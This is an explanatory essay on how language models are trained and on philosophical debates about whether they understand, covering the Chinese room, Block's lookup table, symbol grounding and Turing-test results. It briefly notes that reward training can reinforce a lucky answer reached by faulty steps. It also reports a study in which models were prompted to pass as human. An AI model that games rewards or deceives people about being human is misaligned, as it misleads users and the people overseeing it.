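Backpropagation can train networks of many designs, and they learn at very different rates. Before 2017, the leading design for text was the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It reads one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers to represent what it has read. Information from an early word can be lost at any later step, and the computer can't process the tenth word until it has finished the ninth.

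In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, which uses a procedure called *attention* to let each token draw directly on earlier ones. From each token's list of numbers, the network computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with an earlier token's key by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. In "Jack shook the bank because it was quiet", the comparison for "it" might give "bank" a score of 2 and "Jack" a score of 0. The network raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives "bank" 0.88 and "Jack" 0.12 if we ignore the other words. It then mixes their values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the list for "it". Training sets the weights that produce the queries and keys, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns.

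During training the computer already has the whole passage, so it can process all the tokens at once. That suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared LSTMs with modern transformers at different amounts of *compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. At 10¹⁵ operations, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it needed 26 times as much. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives an extrapolated figure of about 91 times for the amount of compute used to train the original transformer in 2017. An idea whose advantage grows with compute may look unimpressive until enough compute is available.

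### Rewards for correct answers

A model trained to predict text learns to produce what people are likely to write, including their mistakes. Since 2024, developers have also trained models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes, say, eight solutions to a problem. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code, and scores the solution 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If two are correct, the average score is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for each correct solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. Backpropagation then makes the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely.

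No person has to supply the steps. If rechecking a result or trying a second method after the first fails leads to more correct answers, the training reinforces it. A model can therefore learn the alternative methods that Minsky found missing from older programs. This training also differs from imitation in the ordinary sense, because a model can be rewarded for reaching an answer by a method that appears in no human text. But a lucky guess after faulty steps receives the same reward as a sound solution, and this training is hardest to use where no program can check the answer.

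Training after the first stage has brought large gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss in the first stage, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Much of the difference came from training with rewards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, finds that OpenAI's first-stage loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training. Changes in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted this comparison somewhat.

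Pretraining, the first stage, has since improved again. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

Reward training has not made computing power less important, though. A reasoning model writes many more tokens before it answers, so it uses more computation on each question. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks that using more computation to get better answers has probably sped up progress in general.

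### How much came from computing power?

Developers have increased the computation used to train their models much faster than chips have improved, by buying more chips and running them for longer. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable AI models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest current estimate for a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A PDP-10 doing half a million operations a second would need about 60 trillion years to do that many, so nobody in the 1970s could have trained such a model even with complete instructions.

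Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this growth from that of better methods. They first needed a common scale, since a benchmark that is hard for one generation of models is soon too easy for the next. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The number α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 actual scores. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, and the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year.

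Meta's Llama models show how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same, because Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes. Within these families, capability rose by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The best models improved by more than their additional compute could explain, and the unexplained part grew by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and raising e to the result gives about 6, so each year developers could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute they had needed the year before.

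These figures suggest, as a rough estimate, that slightly more than half of the progress came from better methods. If compute grew 4.3-fold a year, it would have added 0.168 × ln 4.3, or about 0.25, to capability each year. Together with the 0.30 from better methods, this accounts for the whole observed gain of 0.55.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave different results, and the range runs from no reduction in compute to a fifty-fold reduction each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

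Evidence from inside one company suggests that better methods account for a larger share of the progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, under a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. If outsiders have overestimated training compute by more for recent models in general than for earlier ones, calculations like that of Ho and colleagues attribute too much of the progress to compute. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

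### An old technique at a larger scale?

Savings in compute can come from better training data rather than a new idea about learning. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer collections cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the people compiling these collections were drawing on the whole Web and training separate programs to pick out the pages that would improve a model most.

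However, Patel and Han warn against dismissing the model recipes. Much of the research on them aimed to keep large training runs from breaking down, which made it possible to use more compute. Small models also benefit more than large ones from careful selection of text, so the balance may differ at full scale.

The claim that AI is an old technique at a larger scale is therefore partly right. Backpropagation is old, and so is the idea of predicting the next piece of a text, which Claude Shannon studied around 1950. According to Epoch AI, most of the measured saving in compute from new algorithms may come from only two changes, the transformer and a correction in 2022, when researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. But an LSTM with today's computers would lag well behind a transformer, and experiments suggest the gap would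 grow with more compute. Those experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so nobody has measured the gap at the scale of current models. It also makes little sense to divide the credit exactly between ideas and compute, because the value of an idea depends on the amount of compute.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training with rewards, thinks the importance of scale is the main lesson of the field's history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers repeatedly build their knowledge of a task into their programs, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a general method that can use more computation overtakes them. One of his examples is a 1970s speech-recognition competition, sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In chess and Go, programs based on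 search and learning later beat those that relied on human understanding of the game. Cyc, which Sutton doesn't mention, also fits the pattern.

His examples do not show that built-in knowledge is useless. He grants that networks for vision use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. People built that in because they knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He wrote that many newcomers to AI favour learning networks with massive computing power over designing any specialised structure.

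Others object that scale without new principles is not a scientific advance. McCarthy's old complaint about new results with no identified mechanism applies to current models. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But no theory predicts the loss at which a model will be able to write a working program or prove a theorem. When OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where. The objection seems fair as a judgement on the science. But Minsky's complaint was mainly about what machines could do, and they can do more now, whether or not anyone can explain it.

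Sutton himself is now pursuing a different approach with his former student Khurram Javed. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Language models start with what people have written, but in 2019 Sutton had already called for agents that can discover as people do, instead of containing what people have discovered.

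### From one task to many

Dreyfus's charge of a first-step fallacy was convincing in the 1970s because researchers had to write new knowledge by hand for each wider subject. Since then, one training method has produced systems that translate, write programs, solve mathematical problems and discuss a story, without developers having to design a new representation for each task.

Ho and colleagues found some evidence of this breadth. They gave each model a single number for capability, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, that number explained about 81% of the variation between models. A single number like this would have been useless for the programs of the 1970s, since nobody could have predicted from MYCIN's skill with antibiotics how well it would stack blocks. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one about recognising places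 from pictures, so what a company chooses to train for still matters.

Models may handle a wider range of tasks partly because people have added training for one task after another. Epoch AI points out that companies spend billions of dollars on data, much of it aimed at tasks they want their models to do well, and on practice problems for reward training. If every new ability needed its own collection of this kind, developers would face the old problem of hand-written knowledge again, only more expensively. But practice problems provide tasks and a way to check the answers, so the model has to find the solutions itself, whereas people wrote the solutions into MYCIN's rules. The model also starts with an ability to read and write that it can use across all these tasks.

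Forecasts of general intelligence no longer rest on early success alone, since the same method has worked on many tasks of increasing difficulty, but they are still extrapolations. Reward training has worked best where a program can check the answers, which it can't do for much of what people do, such as raising a child or settling a quarrel. Tasks like these are one place where progress toward general intelligence could stop.

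## Could a machine behave as if it understood and understand nothing?

Several philosophers and linguists have argued that a machine could hold any conversation as well as a person can and still understand nothing. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Ned Block, a philosopher then at MIT, thought it matters how a machine produces its replies, however good they are. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller thought that no system could learn what words mean from text alone. These arguments have different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

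### Searle's Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used as his example the story programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he leaves in a rage without paying, one of these programs could answer that he did not eat it. The story never says so, but the program contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle had no objection to using such programs as tools for studying the mind, which he called *weak AI*. He objected to *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand it.

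Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes and handing other characters back. He doesn't know that the batches are background knowledge about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story, or that the characters he returns are answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English. To the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese.

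The argument has three premises:

1. A program consists of formal operations, which identify symbols only by their shape.
2. A person could carry out the operations of any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

If all three are true, running a program isn't enough for understanding. In Searle's terms, the computer has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (what the symbols mean). He called the missing feature *intentionality*, the property of being about something. The belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather.

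Defenders of the *systems reply* challenge the third premise. They grant that the man understands no Chinese, but argue that the whole system does, including the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That answer wrongly assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing he contains can understand. A modern laptop can run a program that imitates a 1980s home computer, and the imitated computer can run out of memory while the laptop has plenty to spare. A system can therefore have properties that its host lacks. Searle considered a version of this idea, in which the man has separate subsystems for English and Chinese, and replied that the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objected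 that the same reasoning would make his stomach understand things, since at some level of description it processes information. The stomach seems a poor comparison, because anyone reading its states as answers about hamburgers would have to put the answers into the code used to interpret them.

Searle accused his critics of begging the question by insisting that the system must understand. He had a point, but he also begged the question when he claimed that the Chinese subsystem knows only squiggles. His story shows that someone can carry out a program without gaining the understanding the program is supposed to produce, but it leaves open whether anything else gains that understanding.

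The image of a man with a rule book also suggests a much smaller process than any that could produce the room's answers. A language model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. A person doing one operation a second without rest would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Searle's second premise concerns what is possible in principle, so the size of the process doesn't refute it. But nobody can picture such a process in any detail, which is a reason to distrust the strong impression that there is no understanding in the room.

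Supporters of the *robot reply* proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would have causal connections with things. Searle pointed out that they were conceding that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and follows his rules as before. Searle considers only what the man inside understands, which is also the weakness of his answer to the systems reply.

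Another group suggested simulating every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man turning valves on a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and found no understanding in the man or the pipes. He concluded that such a simulation copies the brain's pattern of activity but leaves out its causal powers. If engineers replaced a Chinese-speaking woman's nerve cells one by one with devices that passed on exactly the same signals, she would still say that she understood Chinese. She would seem sincere to everyone, but Searle's view has the odd consequence that she could be wrong.

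Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. He compared understanding to photosynthesis and the production of milk, which depend on particular chemistry, and left it to experiment whether a different chemistry could also produce understanding. He wrote that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to make them wet, so nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand. But a simulated calculation gives the right sum, and a program that simulates a chess player plays chess. The comparison with rain supports Searle only if understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic, which his opponents deny. He also never identified which causal powers of the brain produce understanding, so nobody could check whether a machine has them.

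### Block's table of replies

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine much simpler than Searle's. A team of programmers with unlimited time lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour, as long as one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep that party consistent, they write what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them.

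Block argued against the idea that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. His machine has this capacity, but he wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all it does is search a list. So the capacity can't be enough for intelligence, and the process that produces the behaviour must matter too.

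Block answered the objection that every program owes its abilities to programmers by arguing that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, just as people do even though their parents raised them. His machine is different because a programmer had already thought of each of its jokes and put it on the list. He compared it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliance of his games belongs to the grandmasters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process.

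The list would be impossibly long. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, since context makes most letters easy to guess, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. Ten thousand characters, which is about 2,000 words or ten minutes of speech, allow about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ conversations, or 10³⁰¹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

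Block discussed an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ for a conversation of about the same length, a hundred sentences of twenty words. It is lower because it assumes only about half a bit per character. Block also noted that the programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each possible sequence of remarks by the other person. If that person does half the talking, 5,000 characters, the machine needs about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ entries, which is just as impractical.

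He replied that size is irrelevant to a definition. If it is logically possible for a machine to have the capacity without intelligence, then the two are not the same thing. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, accepted this, but in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) he asked what a judge could conclude about a machine that exists in the actual universe.

A recording that happens to fit one conversation takes up little space, but the machine must be ready before the judge chooses what to say. Shieber compared the judge's choices to darts thrown at random at a partly red board, where the proportion landing on red shows roughly how much of the board is red. If a machine could reply sensibly in less than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in at least 75% of those a judge tried would be about 1 in 500 after 100 trials, and about 1 in 10²⁷ after 1,000.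 Memorising even half of all possible conversations would require an impossibly long list.

Shieber then generously assumed that the observable universe could store one bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space. Rounded well upwards, this gives 10²⁰⁰ bits. Since the number of conversations doubles with each character, a list of that size would cover conversations of only about 670 characters, or 140 words. A conversation of less than a minute would therefore expose a machine that relied on memory. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that his machine's tapes could fit inside a human head. Shieber answered that, according to current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, whatever its matter is made of.

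Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounted for the time a machine needs to fetch its replies from storage. A store as large as the universe could support about 37 seconds of talk, and a universe ten times older would add less than a second. But signals from the far side of such a store would take billions of years to arrive. If the signals must arrive during the conversation, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a store with a one-mile radius and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, it is under 6 seconds.

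The same arithmetic applies to language models. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If it were a complete table of replies, it could cover conversations of only about 44 characters, or nine words. Current models can discuss an unfamiliar document for pages, so they must compute their replies from something far more compact than a list of conversations. They could still have memorised answers to popular questions, and a judge who asked only those questions wouldn't find out.

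Shieber's calculation leaves open whether a compact process could also lack intelligence. Block suggested that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. He also described a computer that worked out the movement of every particle in someone's body and used the result to control a robot. The robot would behave exactly like that person without an enormous list, but Block still thought it would not be intelligent. This is much less obvious than his verdict on the table, because nobody thought of the robot's remarks in advance. In 2002 Block told Shieber that a similar claim of his own, about simulating a person's psychology, went too far.

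### Can text alone teach meaning?

Searle and Block both supposed that a machine's behaviour could be perfect. Other critics doubt that a machine trained on text could get that far. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own, not just meanings supplied by the people who read the output. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters.

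Harnad proposed to connect some symbols directly to perception. A system would keep *icons*, records resembling what its senses received, and would learn the features that distinguish one category from another. Once it could recognise and name horses and stripes, it could learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse. It would then have a good chance of recognising its first zebra. On this account, most words can take their meaning from other words, as long as some words are tied to perception.

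*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied the problem to language models. It defined *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, in particular the speaker's *communicative intent* (what the speaker wants to achieve). To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it, but training on text supplies only the expressions. Bender and Koller concluded that no amount of text contains enough information for any learner to work out how expressions relate to intents.

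They illustrated this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. Eventually it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has made for coconuts, the octopus can't picture a coconut or a rope, but it remembers how the other speaker used to answer similar messages and replies with praise. Then a bear attacks her. She has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

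Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models answer it with usable advice. The octopus may fail mainly because it has only two people's conversations to learn from, whereas a language model is trained on survival manuals, accounts of bear attacks and a good deal of physics. Bender and Koller held that any system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Unlike Searle's argument, this part of their case is an empirical prediction, and their own example of it no longer holds.

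Their main premise, that form carries too little information, is also open to doubt. A table of driving distances between towns is only text, yet someone could use it to draw a fairly good map of where the towns lie in relation to one another. The table would not show which way is north or which dot stands for the town outside the window, and Harnad's dictionary learner lacks the same kind of link to the world. Text written by people who live in a world may similarly contain information about how things in that world are related, and researchers have looked inside models for representations of those relations.

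Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the slogan "stochastic parrot" in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that readers supply the coherence they find in a model's text. ELIZA's users did this, and so does the islander when she takes the octopus's praise as a considered opinion. But many programs written by language models run, and whether a program runs doesn't depend on how a reader interprets it. Lin prefers to call the models simulators of discourse and task performance. He suggests asking which tasks a system can do reliably and what kind of agency people assume when they describe it.

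In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning need not lie outside language, because a concept gets much of its meaning from its *conceptual role*, the way it connects with other concepts. For example, knowing what a piggy bank is partly means knowing that it holds coins, that coins rattle, and that a silent bank is probably empty. Many words, such as "justice", also have no object to point to. On this view, researchers can't tell whether a model grasps a concept from its training data and training goal. They have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

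Conceptual role has trouble explaining what concepts refer to, however. Two sets of concepts could have the same internal structure and concern different things, just as the same map could fit two groups of towns. Philosophers of language have offered another explanation. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could apply it correctly. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers that leads back to the person who first received it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this idea to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They point out that models are trained on words with a history of use rather than on bare shapes, and this history may be enough for the models' words to refer to things.

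This is a good reply to the claim that reference needs direct contact with an object, since people today can refer to Aristotle without having met him. It is less conclusive about models, because Kripke required each speaker in the chain to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. Anyone who doubts that models mean anything will also doubt that they have such intentions. Referring to something also takes little understanding, since Putnam could refer to elms while knowing almost nothing about them.

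Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely on form, and leading models have had other training for years. As an example, Bender and Koller imagined a model that had read a great many Java programs, with no record of what the programs do when run. Reward training on programming problems now supplies that kind of information. People's ratings of replies also carry some information about what they wanted when they wrote their requests.

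Many models also learn from pictures paired with descriptions, so they can pick out a coconut in a photograph, which the octopus couldn't do. Others control robots, turning camera images and spoken instructions into motor commands. Such a system can learn that a rope is too weak when its camera shows the rope breaking. This meets much of what Harnad asked for, although many models learned most of their language from text and only later connected it to images, the reverse of the order he proposed. It would not satisfy Searle, because in his view the camera only adds more symbols.

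### Understanding as an ability

Shieber compares two ways of thinking about intelligence. Someone can fake a cold by coughing, because a real cold also has a hidden cause. But it makes no sense to say that someone who has spoken perfect Italian for an hour is faking fluency, because speaking that way is what fluency is. People who think of understanding as an ability treat it like fluency, while those who think it needs something more treat it like a cold, though they disagree about what else it needs.

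| What understanding requires | What behaviour could show |
|---|---|
| The ability to use information correctly across varied tasks | Behaviour can confirm it, with a small and calculable risk of error |
| That ability, produced by a suitable inner process (Block) | Behaviour can rule out some processes, such as a complete table of replies, but can't identify the one at work |
| Words connected to things (Harnad; Bender and Koller) | Behaviour can show that a system picks out the right things, but not how its words came to refer to them |
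| Intentionality, produced by causal powers like the brain's (Searle) | Behaviour gives a reason to assume it, until someone discovers that a program explains the behaviour |
| Experience of grasping a meaning | Behaviour can't confirm it without a theory that links behaviour to experience |

Searle wrote that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, it would be rational to suppose that it had a mind, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. He thought people should drop this supposition once they learned that the robot ran on a program. Vannacci's reply to Chen and his colleagues makes the same kind of argument, with text prediction as the rival explanation. Both arguments depend largely on whether a mechanical explanation of behavior competes with one that appeals to understanding. A description of nerve cells explains everything a person says, and nobody concludes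 from this that the person doesn't understand.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a strong form of the ability view. He holds that what a brain thinks and believes depends only on which outputs it would produce for which inputs, however it is wired. He tests this against a version of Block's machine. Surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the body by radio to a computer that looks up every movement in a vast set of spreadsheets, and the body goes on behaving exactly as before. Pelczar accepts that the spreadsheets have a mind, though most philosophers who define mental states by what they do would deny it because the processing inside is of the wrong kind. But he doesn't think anyone can yet tell whether existing language models think.

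Defenders of the ability view can instead agree with Block that a table of replies understands nothing and add that no such table could exist. For any machine that could be built, a long and varied record of success is then good evidence of an ability that goes beyond the recorded cases. People ordinarily judge understanding this way. A teacher checks whether a pupil understands fractions by setting a new problem, not by examining the pupil's brain. Critics can answer that the teacher already knows the pupil is human and so takes for granted whatever else understanding requires. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that understanding fractions requires anything beyond the ability.

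The choice between these accounts depends partly on what we use the word "understand" for. Someone who needs a translator wants a reliable ability to translate, but ability alone doesn't settle whether a machine can suffer or whether its promises are sincere.

### Does understanding require consciousness?

A being is conscious, as the term is used here, if it feels like something to be that being. Much of the Chinese room argument's appeal comes from imagining how it would feel to be the man inside. He reads "hamburger" in English and knows what it means, but the Chinese characters for the same word mean nothing to him. If understanding includes the feeling of knowing what a word means, then a machine that isn't conscious understands nothing, whatever it can do.

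Searle connected understanding to consciousness because he thought a mental state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject this link can hold that a program produces understanding without producing consciousness. The reverse also seems possible, since a robot might be as conscious as a dog and understand no language.

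There are good reasons to separate understanding from the feeling of understanding. A woman who knows Italian still understands it during dreamless sleep, in the sense that she won't have to relearn it when she wakes. In psychology experiments, a word flashed too briefly for people to notice can help them recognise a related word faster, so some processing of meaning seems to happen without awareness. People can also feel that they understand something when they understand little of it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people believed they understood how everyday devices such as zips worked, but lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to write out an explanation.

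Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can reply that the sleeping woman counts as understanding Italian only because she can wake up and consciously use it, and that the flashed words produce nothing as rich as following a story. These replies support the view that the fullest human understanding requires consciousness, but they don't show that a system without consciousness understands nothing. Pelczar separates thought from consciousness in another way. He identifies thought with the relation between input and output, but holds that experience accompanies that relation only because of a law of nature. On his view, a machine that matched a human brain's inputs and outputs would be conscious, though the meaning of "thinking" doesn't guarantee it.

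### Why a model's reports of feelings prove little

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the *Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA, one of Google's language models, was sentient. He said he could recognise a person by talking to it, whether it had a brain or a billion lines of code. Two days later Block replied, in a passage Pelczar quotes, that the only systems we are sure are sentient work mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back. He added that it would be foolish to assume this is unimportant.

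There is reason to doubt Lemoine's method whether or not biology matters. In *What has feelings?* (2023), the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called the difficulty the *gaming problem*. People write constantly about pain, pleasure, loneliness and the fear of death. A model trained to predict their writing predicts better by learning when and how a person would say such things. It will therefore produce convincing signs of experience whether or not it has any, and it doesn't need to intend any deception to do so.

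A model trained on human descriptions of feelings can produce similar ones whether or not it is conscious, so its descriptions are not good evidence of consciousness. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is conscious. If conscious and unconscious models trained on the same text are both 95% likely to describe feelings, hearing such a description leaves the estimate at 10%. Suppose they also think there is a 10% chance that a crab feels pain, and then see it guard an injured claw. If a crab that feels pain has an 80% chance of doing this and one that doesn't has a 20% chance, their estimate should rise to about 31%. The crab's behaviour is informative because crabs haven't learned it from human descriptions of pain.

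A model's denial that it has feelings is no more reliable than a claim to have them, because either may reflect its training. Developers can train a model to say that it is only a program, or that it is uncertain about its own nature, whether or not it has any experience.

People also readily see minds in language. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The habit was sensible for most of history, because until recently only people could use words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances. Descartes took that ability as the one reliable outward sign of thought. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with current models. Freire and colleagues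 answer that a more lasting impression might be a stronger form of the same illusion. They are right about the impression, but their answer is less persuasive about abilities, because ELIZA's users lost the impression when the program failed at things that current models can do.

Susan Schneider, a philosopher, and Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist, proposed a way around the problem in 2017. Developers would keep all human talk of consciousness away from a system, then see whether it arrived at ideas such as a mind surviving the body's death. This is hard to do with a language model, because references to feeling run through novels, medical advice and product reviews. A model that had read none of this might not know enough language to take the test. Andrews and Birch look instead for signs that a system can't pick up by copying what people write. This requires a theory of which internal processes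 produce experience, and researchers don't agree on one.

The gaming problem affects claims to understand as well, since a model can write "I see what you mean" whether or not it understands, just as it can describe a pain it doesn't have. The problem doesn't affect ability in the same way, because a system can't regularly solve unfamiliar problems without some way of working them out.

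## Why has passing tests of understanding not settled the matter?

Machines have now passed two of the best-known tests of whether a machine thinks or understands. In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a typed conversation in which a machine tries to pass as a person. The Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the other test, a set of puzzles about pronouns, in 2010. These results did not end the argument, because doing well on the tests may take less understanding than people had assumed, or a different ability.

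### Turing's imitation game

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with one based on a party game. In the game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from another room, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which while the man pretends to be the woman. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, points out that Turing compared a single-player version to an oral examination, which can show whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

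Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The organisers of a 2014 contest treated this forecast as the pass mark and announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) objects that Turing's actual criterion was the comparison with the man and the woman.

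The main evidence that language models can win the game comes from a San Diego experiment, which Jones and Bergen (2026) describe in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first released the results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages on a split screen with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Everyone played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness, which gave 1,023 usable games.

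Some of the language models got a minimal prompt, which told them that they were about to take a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, and gave them background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, the keyword program from 1966, to check that interrogators could recognise an obvious machine. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

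| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. They chose it only half as often with the minimal prompt, even though its knowledge and ability to reason were the same. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, though it can do far more. The scores must therefore depend heavily on something other than understanding.

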